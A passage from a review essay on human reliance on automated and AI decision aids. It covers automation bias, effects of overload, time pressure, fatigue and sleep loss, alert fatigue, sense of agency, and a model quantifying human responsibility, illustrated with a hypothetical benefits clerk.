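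There is much less evidence that people hand decisions to machines to escape blame. Hüholt's participants delegated more to an AI and felt less responsible, but Feier's did not clearly use the machine more, even though it may have protected them from blame. A direct test would replace Bartling and Fischbacher's second player with a machine and compare how often people use it when receivers can punish and when they can't.

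The clerk's habits could also reveal her motive. If she wanted to avoid blame, she would leave the painful refusals to the software and sign the grants herself, even if a grant took longer to read. She would also make sure claimants knew the refusal came from the computer. She would have no reason to do this if she only wanted to save time, and she would be unlikely to do it if, as Shaw and Nave suggest, she had mistaken the machine's reasoning for her own.

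A person might read a whole file, conclude that the software's recommendation is probably wrong, and confirm it anyway. If she overrides the software and is wrong, the error is hers alone, but if she follows it, she can point to the recommendation. A supervisor who saw the confirmation but did not know that she had kept the file open for twenty minutes would assume she had skipped the check.

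## Whether overload, time pressure and tiredness increase reliance on machines

If tiredness or the effort of checking leads people to accept a machine's answers, they should accept more of them when they are tired or overloaded. Researchers have tested this, but "overload" and "fatigue" cover at least five different pressures, and evidence about one is not evidence about the others. A clerk reading a file might have to answer the telephone at the same time (several tasks at once), have two hundred pages to get through (too much information), or have only six minutes to finish (a deadline). She might also start the file after seven hours of work (long time on task) or after a night awake (lost sleep).

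Researchers also differ in whether they measure reliance or only overreliance. A busy clerk who accepts more advice from a good system may make better decisions than she would alone.

### Many tasks at once

Much of the early research concerned aircraft cockpits, where pilots do some tasks and automated systems do others. Psychologists call it automation complacency when people monitor an automated system too little to notice its failures. In two experiments published in 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people track a target and manage fuel by hand in a flight simulation while an automated system watched for engine malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions the system missed, and they caught far fewer when its reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. But when watching for malfunctions was their only task, they did well in both conditions.

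Complacency therefore occurred only when the person was busy and the machine performed consistently. Someone who also has to manage fuel has good reason to look away from gauges that seem not to need watching.

In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a theory that explains complacency and automation bias in terms of attention. According to Wohleber et al. (2019), the theory treats overloaded attention as a source of both, especially when the automation is reliable and does most of the work. Automation bias can lead to omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows the machine's wrong advice. The clerk would make an omission error if she missed a forged payslip because no warning appeared. If the theory is right, automation that actually reduces people's workload should make them less prone to both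 kinds of error.

Experienced people can become complacent too. In a 2005 experiment, fewer experienced air-traffic controllers noticed a conflict between aircraft when a detection aid failed than when they had no aid. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) point out that automation bias can also affect people doing a single task.

Having many tasks can even make people use a machine less. In an experiment that Wohleber et al. summarise, Lin and colleagues had people control several simulated drones under very heavy demands. Overload made participants less accurate at surveillance and led them to neglect more of it, and to use the automation less.

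The difference may come from what happened when a busy person did nothing. In the 1993 experiments, the automated system kept monitoring the engine, so anyone who ignored the engine was relying on the system. In the version of the drone simulator that Wohleber et al. used, a recommendation had no effect until the participant opened the task and responded. If Lin's version worked the same way, participants who ran out of time would have left both the task and the recommendation untouched.

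### More information than a person can check

*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers often describe information overload with an upside-down U curve, in which more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse. The curve doesn't show whether an overwhelmed person turns to a machine, guesses, or puts the decision off.

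In a 2017 review, Lyell and Coiera questioned the common view that automation bias occurs only when people have several tasks. They drew attention to verification complexity, which is how hard it is to check the machine's output. Suppose the software recommends refusing a claim because the claimant earned too much. The clerk can check this in seconds if the file holds one payslip. If it holds payslips from three employers and eleven months of bank statements, checking the same recommendation takes far longer, and the clerk is more likely to miss a mistake.

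People seem to overrely more when checking is hard. In *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, Zhang and Reicherts (2025) look back on two of their group's studies, which used different methods and tasks. In both, participants could often judge when to follow the AI on easy decisions but became much more overreliant on difficult ones. Zhang and Reicherts think that people who are very unsure of the answer have little choice but to accept the recommendation, because it does little to help them understand the problem. Vasconcelos and colleagues' participants likewise overrelied more in medium-sized mazes than in small ones when they were shown no route.

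A task can be difficult even when there is little to read. A single blurred X-ray can be harder to judge than a hundred clear bank statements, and a rested person with all afternoon to study it may still have to trust the machine. These studies are good evidence that people rely on a machine when they can't check its answer, but weaker evidence about people who could check it if they had less to read.

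Figliè and colleagues had 134 people who make decisions in industry complete three manufacturing tasks, each requiring them to combine more pieces of information than the last. Some used a dashboard of charts and tables, and others asked a chatbot questions. The chatbot made the work feel less demanding overall and sped up the simpler tasks, but both advantages shrank as the tasks became more complex. Neither group was consistently more accurate, and participants did not prefer the chatbot as the only basis for later decisions.

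Figliè and colleagues found no sign that too much information makes people depend on a chatbot. However, they asked participants how willing they would be to rely on the system, and didn't measure whether participants accepted wrong answers. People may not act as they say they would. In one flight-simulator experiment, every pilot who received a false alert to shut down an engine did so, although the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would have reduced its power to idle instead.

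Zhang and Reicherts found a similar tension when their group interviewed pilots about AI in the cockpit. The pilots said they would not trust the AI blindly, but they also rejected reviewing every recommendation. Complex decisions take more effort to review, so a pilot would have the least time for it in an emergency. The interviews can't show whether a busy pilot would end up trusting the AI blindly or reviewing every recommendation.

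### Deadlines

Rosbach and colleagues tested the effect of deadlines on 28 pathology experts, 25 of them qualified pathologists. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Doctors need this figure before some genetic tests, because a sample with too few tumour cells can produce a false negative. Experts usually estimate it by eye, since counting the cells takes too long for routine work.

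Each expert judged the images alone and then, after at least two weeks, judged them again with an estimate from an AI system. In each round, they judged half of the images under a countdown of ten seconds per image. The AI was a real, working system that was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

To measure reliance, the researchers compared how far the final estimate was from the expert's first estimate and from the AI's:

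weight on AI = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

The vertical bars mean the size of a difference, regardless of its sign. A weight of 0 means the expert kept her first estimate, and a weight of 1 means she adopted the AI's. If she first estimated 20 per cent, saw the AI's 40 per cent and settled on 30, her weight would be 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5.

Experts gave the AI's estimate an average weight of 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.017) but small. If an expert and the AI were 20 points apart, the expert's final estimate would be about one point closer to the AI's with the countdown than without it.

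The measure may also exaggerate the change because it counts movement away from the AI's estimate as well as towards it. If the same expert had ended at 10 per cent, further from the AI, her weight would still be 10 / (30 + 10) = 0.25. Any inconsistency between her two estimates for an image can therefore count as reliance. Working alone, the experts were off by 13.6 percentage points on average without the countdown and by 15.3 with it. If hurried estimates are also less consistent, the measured weight could rise even if the AI had no more influence. Nobody judged the images twice without the AI, so the size of this inconsistency is unknown.

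The researchers also used a statistical model that does take direction into account. In this model, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it, which supports their conclusion. But because the AI was often right, part of the movement towards it in this model could come from experts seeing the images more accurately the second time. However, the experts still moved towards the AI when its estimates were poor, though less strongly.

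The countdown did not make the experts abandon right answers more often. For this comparison, the researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 per cent, the threshold for one kind of genetic test. In 38 of the 560 judgments with AI, or about 7 per cent, an expert had been right alone but switched to a wrong answer by following the AI. Nineteen of these happened with the countdown and 19 without it. In another 29 judgments, an expert corrected a wrong answer by following the AI.

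The 7 per cent is a share of all 560 judgments, including those in which the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. The experts must therefore have followed a higher share of the harmful advice.

When experts followed the AI to the wrong side, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe. But there were only 19 cases in each condition and the estimates varied widely, so chance could easily produce a gap this large.

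The extra reliance may have helped the experts somewhat. With the AI's help, their average error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it. The countdown increased their error by 1.7 points when they worked alone but by only 0.5 with the AI, although the difference between these increases was not statistically significant. People who have no time to look properly may be right to rely more on a second opinion.

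Experience seemed to matter more than the countdown. In the researchers' model, experts with more than 15 years of experience gave the AI about 0.18 less weight than those with under five years, three times the difference the countdown made. But only two participants had under five years of experience.

Other experiments on time pressure have had mixed results. Rosbach and colleagues cite one by Rice and colleagues in which people depended more on automation under time pressure. They also cite one by Rieger and Manzey in which people depended on it less. Shaw and Nave's 30-second limit did not make people follow a chatbot's faulty advice more often. But their participants had to write a question first, while the pathologists already had the AI's estimate in front of them.

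A countdown also differs from time pressure at work. Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists usually feel short of time because they have many cases, not because each one has a time limit. With 80 files and eight hours, the clerk could spend twenty minutes on a difficult claim and confirm the next ten at a glance, whereas the pathologists in the study could not save time on an easy image to spend on a hard one.

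### Long shifts and repeated use

The best test of the effects of prolonged work is a study in which 131 psychology students controlled four simulated drones for two hours. Wohleber, Calhoun and colleagues first reported the results in *The Impact Of Automation Reliability And Operator Fatigue On Performance And Reliance* (2016), and Wohleber et al. analysed them in more detail in 2019.

The researchers made the mission deliberately monotonous, with about two tasks a minute. In the easier surveillance task, students counted the green diamonds among other shapes on a map, and the automation suggested a number. In the harder one, the automation marked the tanks it classified as hostile, and students decided whether to authorise a strike. Enemy tanks differed only slightly from friendly ones in dimensions and gun length. The automation was right 86.7 per cent of the time for 67 students and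 60 per cent of the time for the other 64.

The students became much less engaged, by about 1.3 standard deviations. On the tank task, they confirmed fewer of the machine's recommendations as the two hours went on, whereas they should have confirmed more if tired people save effort by trusting the machine. The fall was steeper for those with the unreliable automation, but it also occurred among those whose automation was right 86.7 per cent of the time. There was no clear trend on the diamond task.

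Wohleber et al. had predicted the opposite. They suggest that students stopped evaluating the automation's advice as they tired because they saw doing so as an additional task. That is plausible for advice that takes effort to read, but here the students had to respond to the recommendation anyway, and confirming it without looking at the tanks would have been the least work.

The students may have learned how often the automation was wrong. They confirmed too many of its recommendations at first, given its accuracy, so some decline was sensible. But by the end they were confirming too few, and their accuracy on the tanks fell for much of the second hour before recovering in the last 15 minutes. Careless guessing might explain the drops in both confirmations and accuracy. A student who chose at random whether to authorise a strike would agree with the machine half the time, which would look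 like reduced reliance and would also lower accuracy.

The students' own ratings don't support a simple link with tiredness either. Those who said they felt less engaged at the end had not relied on the automation noticeably more or less than the others during the second hour.

In 2023 Zhang and three colleagues published an experiment on whether long, tiring laboratory sessions caused the overreliance that AI researchers often report. According to Zhang and Reicherts's summary, overreliance grew over repeated interactions with an AI that recommended a complete answer, even when those interactions were short and spread over a longer period.

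Tiredness is a poor explanation for that growth, since participants could rest between sessions. Accepting the recommendation might have become a habit. Zhang and Reicherts instead think people find it hard to stay engaged with a decision when a machine gives them a finished answer. Participants may also have come to trust the AI more.

If tiredness were the cause, the clerk would check well every morning and poorly every afternoon, and a break would help. If the cause were habit or growing trust, she might check less on a Monday morning in her tenth week with the software than on a Friday afternoon in her first, and more breaks would not address the cause.

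### Lost sleep

Researchers in Berlin tested how sleep loss affected 32 engineering students who supervised a simulated life-support system. An automated aid diagnosed faults, and for half of the students it also carried out the repair once they confirmed it. The students could check each diagnosis by opening readings from tanks and valves. The researchers told them the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check its diagnoses.

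Each student worked one four-hour session during the day and another from four to eight in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. All the aid's diagnoses were correct until near the end of the second session, when it got one wrong. Half the students had their second session during the day and half had it at night, so the researchers could compare how rested and sleepy people responded to the same mistake.

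Seven of the 16 rested students followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with one of the 16 sleepy students. If sleep loss made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about four times in a hundred.

Across both sessions, the students also checked more thoroughly at night. They opened 97 per cent of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92 per cent during the day, and took 22.7 seconds to order a repair, compared with 19.6. The longer time could partly reflect slower thinking, but sleepiness alone would not lead anyone to open more readings.

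The researchers suggest that sleepy students knew they were likely to make mistakes and took more care to compensate, which left them less effort for other things. They rated the night session as more demanding, and their responses to a secondary task slowed as the session went on. Those who had the more automated aid also struggled more at night when they had to manage faults without it.

The students' care may have depended on the circumstances. They expected to be tired, had been warned about the aid, and had time to open the readings. The researchers think sleepy people may check more mainly when the workload is low, because checking helps them stay awake. A junior doctor at the end of a night shift on a crowded ward already has plenty to do, so that reason for checking would not apply. The experiment was also small, and each student saw the aid fail only once. Even so, it is direct evidence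 against the idea that tired people always trust machines more.

The daytime results also fit the idea that people grow careless with a reliable machine. The seven rested students who followed the wrong diagnosis had checked less and less during the session. When the aid failed, they opened 61.5 per cent of the necessary readings, while the nine who caught the mistake opened all of them.

### Tired drivers, and machines that make people tired

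The evidence on whether tired drivers choose to let a car drive itself is unclear. In *Fatigue and Voluntary Utilization of Automation in Simulated Driving*, Neubauer, Matthews and colleagues (2012) let drivers in a simulator switch on full automation when they wanted to. Wohleber et al. cite this research as showing that fatigued drivers are more likely to turn it on. But Matthews's slides *Accounting for Fatigue in Systems Design and Operations*, which summarise the same experiment, report that drivers who felt more engaged before the drive used the automation more. Matthews worked on all three, so the conflict can't be explained by outsiders misunderstanding the experiment. Both findings might be true if alert drivers were readier to try the automation and drivers who tired during the journey also turned to it, but the slides do not show this.

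The drivers in that experiment chose whether to use the automation. The 44 who used it became more distressed over the drive than the 49 who did not. The automation may have distressed them, or drivers who were already finding the drive unpleasant may have been keener to use it.

Other experiments show more clearly that automation can cause tiredness. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Monotony Promotes Sleepiness in Self-Driving Vehicles* describes a German test of 60 people in a driving simulator. They tired more quickly when the car drove itself, especially if they were sleepy beforehand. Letting drivers choose whether to use automation may not help. In a 35-minute simulated drive described in *individual differences and automation choice simulated driving*, drivers with this choice were no better protected from fatigue than drivers without automation, and they responded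 more slowly to a sudden event.

Checking an AI's work can be tiring too. In *Defining AI Fatigue in Academic Contexts*, Miranda, Parreño and Rivera (2026) analysed answers from 1,054 university students in the Philippines about using chatbots for their studies. Some described mental exhaustion from checking many outputs, or from rereading them because the AI kept giving different answers. Others said they asked the AI before they had tried to think. Miranda and colleagues propose a cycle in which students use AI to save effort, grow tired of dealing with it, and find it harder to work without it.

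The students' answers are weak evidence of how common this is, partly because the researchers asked them directly whether they had ever felt tired, overwhelmed or unmotivated when using AI. The researchers didn't test whether tired students accepted more wrong answers. But if machines can make people tired, a survey finding more tiredness among heavy users would not show that tiredness made them rely on the machine.

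### Too many alerts

Overloaded people may also ignore a machine, particularly one that keeps interrupting them. Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to warnings after receiving too many, most of them false or unimportant. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites hospital figures in which between 85 and 99.4 per cent of alarms were invalid and intensive-care nurses faced as many as 350 alarms per bed per day. False alarms made staff slower to respond to real emergencies.

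Computer security teams have the same problem. Conklin and colleagues cite a 2023 report by the security company Vectra AI, in which teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and said that 83 per cent were false. Vectra sells products that deal with such alerts, so it benefits if the problem looks large. But if the figures are right and each alert took five minutes, a team would need about 47 people working eight-hour days to investigate them all. Any smaller team would leave some real attacks among the remaining 17 per cent uninvestigated, however conscientious its members were.

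Ignoring such alerts can be sensible. If an alarm has been false 99 times out of 100, a nurse who leaves a patient to answer it will usually find nothing wrong. The checking rule for the clerk's recommendations applies here too, except that what matters is how often the machine is right rather than how often it is wrong. When alerts are rarely right, the expected benefit of investigating one is small.

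It is hard to tell how far overload itself causes people to dismiss alerts, because someone who receives hundreds of warnings a day usually receives hundreds of false ones. She has less time for each warning and less reason to believe it. An experiment could separate these effects by changing the number of alerts while keeping the proportion of false ones the same.

Conklin and colleagues describe a submarine sailor who operates the combat systems and also watches a security display for a network of nearly a thousand devices. A sign of an intruder may appear in the same list as a notice about old printer software, and some warnings never clear because the fault came with the system. The researchers say an overloaded sailor might stop judging the alerts, either by ignoring the display or by approving whatever the AI concludes about them.

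They propose a system to estimate the sailor's workload from data the submarine already records, such as its depth, the number of vessels nearby and how often it has changed course. When he was busy, the AI would handle more routine alerts itself and show him only the most serious ones, often with a single step of its reasoning instead of the full explanation. It would lower the threshold for showing him an alert when the submarine's communications were active, since an attack would then be more likely.

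Under this design, overload would lead to delegation even if the sailor's behaviour never changed, because the system would take over decisions whenever it rated him as too busy. Conklin and colleagues recognise that he might get used to this and start approving everything, so they would record the alerts the AI handled and make him review a sample. But they have not tested the design on anyone, and they only hypothesise that the submarine's circumstances predict how well people review alerts.

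### When people accept and when they dismiss

These results would make sense together if people under pressure choose whatever response takes the least work. Suppose the clerk's software fills in a ruling, and she has to either press "confirm" or write a justification for disagreeing. When she is busy, she will confirm more. Now suppose the software instead occasionally warns of undeclared income, and she has to write to the claimant's employer unless she presses "dismiss". When she is busy, she will dismiss more. Her manager would see her accept nearly everything from the first system and almost nothing from the second, although she was choosing the quicker response in both cases.

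This explains why the busy participants in the 1993 experiments relied on a system that worked without them, and why nurses stop answering alarms. It may also explain some of the disagreement about the effect of deadlines, since copying a number from the screen takes less time than questioning a chatbot.

But the students who had gone without sleep did more work than they needed to, and the bored drone operators disagreed with the machine more often, although they could have confirmed every recommendation. Pressure on time and attention may well push people towards the easiest response, while tiredness may make some of them more cautious. There is too little research on tiredness to be confident of this, and the drone operators became less accurate rather than more careful.

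Reliance also depends on the machine's record. People may stop watching a system that has always worked and stop listening to one that keeps raising false alarms, even when they have time to spare. A direct test would need to vary the workload and the easiest response separately. Half of the participants could receive recommendations that take effect unless they object, and the other half could receive equally accurate recommendations that take effect only if they agree. If a heavier workload pushes people toward the easiest response, it should increase reliance in the first group and reduce it in the second.

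| Pressure | Effect on reliance | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Several tasks at once | People miss more failures of steady automation, but may use optional advice less | Fairly good for missed failures; weak for optional advice |
| Too much information | People overrely more when answers are hard to check; many false alerts lead them to dismiss warnings | Fairly good for difficulty; weak for volume alone |
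| Deadlines | A small increase among pathologists; other results conflict | Weak |
| Long time on task | A decrease on a hard task and no clear trend on an easier one | Weak: one experiment |
| Lost sleep | People check more and follow fewer wrong answers | Weak to moderate: one small but direct experiment |
| Repeated use, even with rest between sessions | Overreliance grows | Weak to moderate: one direct experiment, with the cause uncertain |

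## Whether working with a machine reduces responsibility, felt and real

A clerk may confirm the software's rulings because she is busy, because checking takes too long, or because she would rather not answer for the result. Her reason doesn't determine how responsible she feels afterwards or how much she actually contributed to the ruling. Much of the research on feeling responsible concerns control, since people seem less likely to feel responsible for an event they don't think they control.

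### Measuring the feeling of control

Psychologists use the term "sense of agency" for the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events. Limerick, Coyle and Moore (2014), in *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, divide it into a feeling and a judgement. The feeling is the background awareness of being the one who acts, which a clerk has while typing even if she isn't thinking about it. The judgement is her conclusion when asked whether she caused something.

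Researchers can measure people's judgement of their own control by asking them to rate it. To measure the feeling of control, many use intentional binding, an effect that Patrick Haggard and his colleagues reported in 2002. When people press a key and hear a tone a moment later, the two seem closer together in time than they were. After an involuntary movement, they seem further apart. Participants either report where a fast-moving clock hand was at each event or estimate the interval, and researchers treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. People may rate their control in a way that flatters them or justifies what they did, but they are less likely to do that when estimating a fraction of a second.

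### Four levels of automation in a flight simulator

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both measures on 13 people with no particular expertise in flying. Each participant supervised a simulated aircraft, which had to change its heading whenever another aircraft appeared on its path. The simulator always detected the conflict, but the researchers varied how much of the remaining work it did.

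| Level of automation | Chooses the new heading | Enters it | Presses the button that puts it into effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Person | Person | Person |
| Second | Machine | Person | Person |
| Third | Machine | Machine | Person |
| Full | Machine | Machine | Machine |

A message then showed whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict. It appeared 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds after the command took effect, and participants estimated the delay. After nine trials at each level, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

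With each step up in automation, participants estimated longer delays and gave lower ratings. The correlation between the two, calculated for each participant across the four levels, averaged −0.84 and varied little between participants. Chance could easily produce a high correlation in one participant, since each is based on only four points, but it would not do so in nearly all of them.

Full automation provides the weakest evidence, because participants pressed nothing and had to time the delay from a light and a sound. The other three levels ended with the same button press, and no manoeuvre took effect without it. Participants had the final say at each of these levels, yet they felt less in control when the machine had done more of the work beforehand. At the third level they were in the same position as a clerk who approves a proposal.

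The experiment was small, and automation made no clear difference to the time estimates when the delay was only 0.75 seconds. Participants could see which steps the machine had taken over, so they may have given the ratings they thought the researchers expected. Such expectations are less likely to have affected the time estimates.

Help from a machine does not always weaken the sense of agency. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) describes a game by Wen and colleagues in which people moved a dot around a screen and the computer discarded their incorrect commands. When a delay made the game very difficult, people felt more in control with this help than when the computer carried out every command. They also played better, although they had less actual control over the dot.

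Success may make people feel in control as long as they can take credit for it. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023) reports that Ueda and colleagues found that the sense of agency rose as automation went from low to medium. It fell once automation passed 90 per cent, even though performance kept improving. A clerk might likewise feel more in control of her files when software adds up the payslips, but less so when it writes the ruling.

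### An assistant that makes mistakes

Vantrepotte and colleagues tested whether a machine's reliability changes people's sense of agency. They analysed data from 34 people who watched a cloud of moving dots among distracting ones and pressed the left or right arrow key to avoid it. On some trials, participants chose the direction. On others, an assistance system chose the direction and participants had to press the matching key. A sound followed each press, and participants estimated the delay.

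One version of the system was on average worse than the participants, one was about as good, and one was better. On half of the trials, the system also displayed its confidence in each direction. The table shows how much shorter the delay seemed than it really was.

| Trials | Perceived shortening (milliseconds) |
|---|---|
| Least reliable system, all trials | 159 |
| Medium system, all trials | 146 |
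| Most reliable system, all trials | 127 |
| Least reliable system, confidence displayed | 184 |
| Most reliable system, confidence displayed | 121 |
| No confidence displayed, system chose | 156 |
| No confidence displayed, participant chose | 121 |

Binding was strongest with the least reliable system, but reliability affected it only when the system displayed its confidence. Vantrepotte and colleagues had predicted that a poor system would strengthen the sense of agency, because people have to make more mental effort to stay in control. They think the display of confidence helped participants judge how much effort to make. On this view, the clerk might feel more involved if her software often made mistakes and showed how confident it was.

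The last two rows are hard to reconcile with the idea that binding measures felt control. Without the display, binding was stronger when the system chose for people than when they chose for themselves, the opposite of what Berberian's participants showed. Vantrepotte and colleagues suggest that binding reflects the mental resources people think they should use. But they measured effort only indirectly and deliberately took no ratings of control, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people felt more in control with the worst system. Participants rated the most reliable system as the most useful and the most satisfying.

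The differences were also small in practical terms. Participants chose from three possible answers, 500 milliseconds apart. When confidence was displayed, the gap between the least and most reliable systems was 63 milliseconds, equivalent to about one answer in eight moving down by one step.

### What binding shows

Intentional binding may have less to do with intention than its name suggests. *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (Suzuki and colleagues, 2019) reports a virtual reality experiment in which binding was just as strong without an intentional action as with one, when what people perceived was matched in time and space. The researchers concluded that people may perceive any cause and its effect as closer together in time, whether or not a person is the cause.

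Other evidence suggests that a person's own action shortens the perceived delay between two events more than causation alone does. *The developmental profile of temporal binding* describes an experiment in which children and adults judged a delay to be shorter when one event caused the other than when the events were unrelated, and shorter still when they had caused the event themselves than when the experimenter had. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* is more sceptical, noting that where researchers have found an effect of intention, it has been rather small.

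Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency*, compared binding with ratings. They had 78 people press a key to produce a tone, reproduce the delay, and rate how confident they were that their key presses had produced the tones. Binding occurred, but people who showed more of it did not give significantly higher ratings. This is compatible with the flight simulator study, which compared each person's results under different levels of automation. One person may generally underestimate delays more than another without feeling more in control, while both underestimate them less as automation increases. Ratings may also have varied too little to reveal a correlation, since every key press in the main condition produced a tone.

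Dewey and Knoblich also describe an experiment by Obhi and Hall in which one person started a movement and another person was moved passively with it. Both people showed binding, but only the one who started the movement reported a sense of agency. Binding alone is therefore weak evidence of felt control. The flight simulator study is more convincing because the ratings changed too. Even if binding reflects only perceived cause and effect, the study's result would still mean that people saw a weaker link between pressing the button and the change of course when the machine had chosen the heading.

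### From control to responsibility

*Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* links the sense of agency to feelings of responsibility and regret. Pagliari and colleagues make the stronger claim that orders inevitably reduce the sense of responsibility. They infer this from an experiment in which people had a weaker sense of agency when they acted under orders than when they chose freely.

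That inference may often be right, but people's sense of responsibility doesn't always match their control. If a supervisor orders the clerk to refuse a claim, the clerk has complete control over the keyboard as she types the letter but may feel little responsibility for the refusal. She may also feel responsible for a refusal she did not make, because she passed on the file without noticing that a page was missing. Felt responsibility doesn't determine how guilty people feel, either. Kirchkamp and Strobel's participants felt less responsible when they shared a decision, but about equally guilty.

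People's feeling of control can also change when their real control does not. Limerick and colleagues describe work by Desantis and colleagues in which people showed weaker binding for their own actions when they believed somebody else had caused the result. *Rethinking personhood and agency* (Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo, 2026) argues that something similar happens with AI, citing research suggesting that the more people regard an AI system as an agent, the less agency they feel themselves, even if their actual control stays the same. It adds that people who see AI this way tend to transfer responsibility to it.

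Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo's article is a philosophical discussion of earlier research and doesn't report a new experiment. Hüholt's 2026 experiments measured felt responsibility directly. People who let an AI decide about a donation felt less responsible than those who decided themselves, but they really had given up the decision. To test Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo's claim, researchers would have to give two groups the same recommendations and the same power to reject them, and make the software seem more like a person to one group. If that group felt less responsible, its members would be misjudging their role.

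### How much the person contributes

To say whether a feeling is mistaken, one needs some measure of the real contribution. Douer and Meyer's measure, which gives the clerk's share of causal responsibility as H(X|Y) / H(X), is a special case of a formula they set out in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. The general formula covers systems in which people and machines divide the work of gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out:

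Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y<sub>1</sub>, …, Y<sub>m</sub>, Y<sub>a</sub>, Y<sub>s</sub>) / H(Z)

Z is the action that finally takes place. Y<sub>1</sub> to Y<sub>m</sub> are the machine's measurements, Y<sub>a</sub> is its analysis of them, and Y<sub>s</sub> is the action it selects. H stands for entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits:

H(Z) = −Σ<sub>z</sub> p(z) log<sub>2</sub> p(z)

Entropy is calculated by multiplying the probability of each possible action z, p(z), by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, adding up the results and reversing the sign. An action that is certain has an entropy of 0, and a choice between two equally likely actions has an entropy of 1 bit. The numerator of the main formula is the entropy that remains, on average, once an onlooker knows everything the machine did. The model assumes that only the person could have produced this remaining uncertainty.

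Suppose that half of the clerk's rulings are grants and half are refusals, so H(Z) is 1. If the software's recommendation predicts her ruling 90 per cent of the time for grants and refusals alike, the remaining entropy is

−0.9 log<sub>2</sub> 0.9 − 0.1 log<sub>2</sub> 0.1 ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 ≈ 0.47

Her share is therefore about 0.47, the figure given earlier for a clerk who departs from eight of 80 recommendations. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

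| How often the recommendation predicts her ruling | Her share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |

The share depends on the mix of cases as well as the proportion of rulings she changes. If the software recommended granting 90 per cent of claims and she departed from one recommendation in ten, her share would be about 0.69, because an onlooker who knew only that most claims succeed would start with less uncertainty about each ruling. Two clerks who depart from recommendations equally often could therefore have different shares if their offices handle different mixes of cases.

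A high share is not necessarily good, either. A clerk who ignored the software and tossed a coin for every file would have a share of 1. A clerk who always did the opposite of what it recommended would have a share of 0, because an onlooker could predict all her rulings from the software's output.

### Better machines and smaller shares

Douer and Meyer used the model to calculate how large a share of the responsibility a perfectly rational person would take. Their example is an autonomous weapon that classifies what it detects as a target or not, while a human operator makes the final decision to fire.

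Detection sensitivity, or d′, measures how well the operator or the machine tells targets from other objects. In the underlying model, each object gives off a signal that tends to be stronger for targets. The signals from targets and from other objects form two overlapping bell curves, and d′ is the distance between their averages in standard deviations. With a cut-off halfway between the averages, an observer with a d′ of 1 classifies about 69 per cent of objects correctly, and one with a d′ of 2.3 classifies about 87 per cent correctly.

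A rational operator adjusts her own cut-off in response to the machine's classification. She needs less evidence of her own to call something a target if the machine has identified it as one, and more if it has not. The better the machine is, the further she should move her cut-offs, and the less often her own evidence will be strong enough to overrule it. Douer and Meyer prove that her share of the responsibility therefore falls as the machine's sensitivity rises, and increases with her own. If she and the machine value the possible outcomes alike, her share approaches 0 as the machine becomes much more sensitive than she is, and 1 as it becomes much less sensitive.

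In a numerical example, the operator's share of the responsibility fell below 20 per cent when the machine's sensitivity was more than double hers, and was close to zero when it was over three times hers. When the two were equally sensitive, her share was between 40 and 60 per cent if both were very sensitive and between 60 and 80 per cent if neither was, because a poor machine gives even a poor operator little useful information.

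The operator's share of responsibility can rise if the machine's settings don't match her view of how bad each kind of mistake is. When the machine was three times as sensitive as she was and its settings matched her priorities, her share was under 10 per cent. It rose to between 40 and 50 per cent when the balance of evidence required for firing was more than ten times as strong for one of them as for the other. Even if the machine detects targets better than she does, she can't simply adopt its decision when that means taking risks she wouldn't accept.

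These results assume that the operator knows how good the machine is and has a different kind of evidence, such as what she can see when the machine relies on radar. The clerk usually reads the same file as the software. She can still contribute if she understands a letter that the software misreads, but where she only repeats its calculation, she has even less reason to depart from its answer than the operator in the model does.

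In the model, the operator's share of responsibility is the same whether she has to authorise each shot or the weapon fires unless she stops it, because she makes the same decision from the same evidence. But Douer and Meyer leave out time, stress and workload. If the clerk runs out of time before she reaches a file, the machine's ruling goes out if she can only veto it, but not if it needs her approval.

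The model also assumes that behaviour is stable. Suppose the clerk reads her 40 morning files and departs from one recommendation in five, then confirms all 40 afternoon files unread. If half the machine's recommendations in each session are grants and she departs from grants and refusals equally often, her share of responsibility for the whole day is about 47 per cent. Calculated for each session, it is 72 per cent in the morning and zero in the afternoon. For systems that change over time, Douer and Meyer recommend repeating the calculation at different times, which would show this difference.

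### How well people judge their share

Douer and Meyer compared the ideal share with the share people actually took, in the factory inspection experiment and a follow-up. In the first experiment, they made the task easier for some students ("strong") than for others ("weak"), and every student used both a weak and a strong classification system. Weak students and systems had a d′ of 1, and strong ones had a d′ of 2.3. The second experiment used 30 weak students and two strong systems. The last column of the table shows how students rated the size of their own contribution, from 1 to 7.

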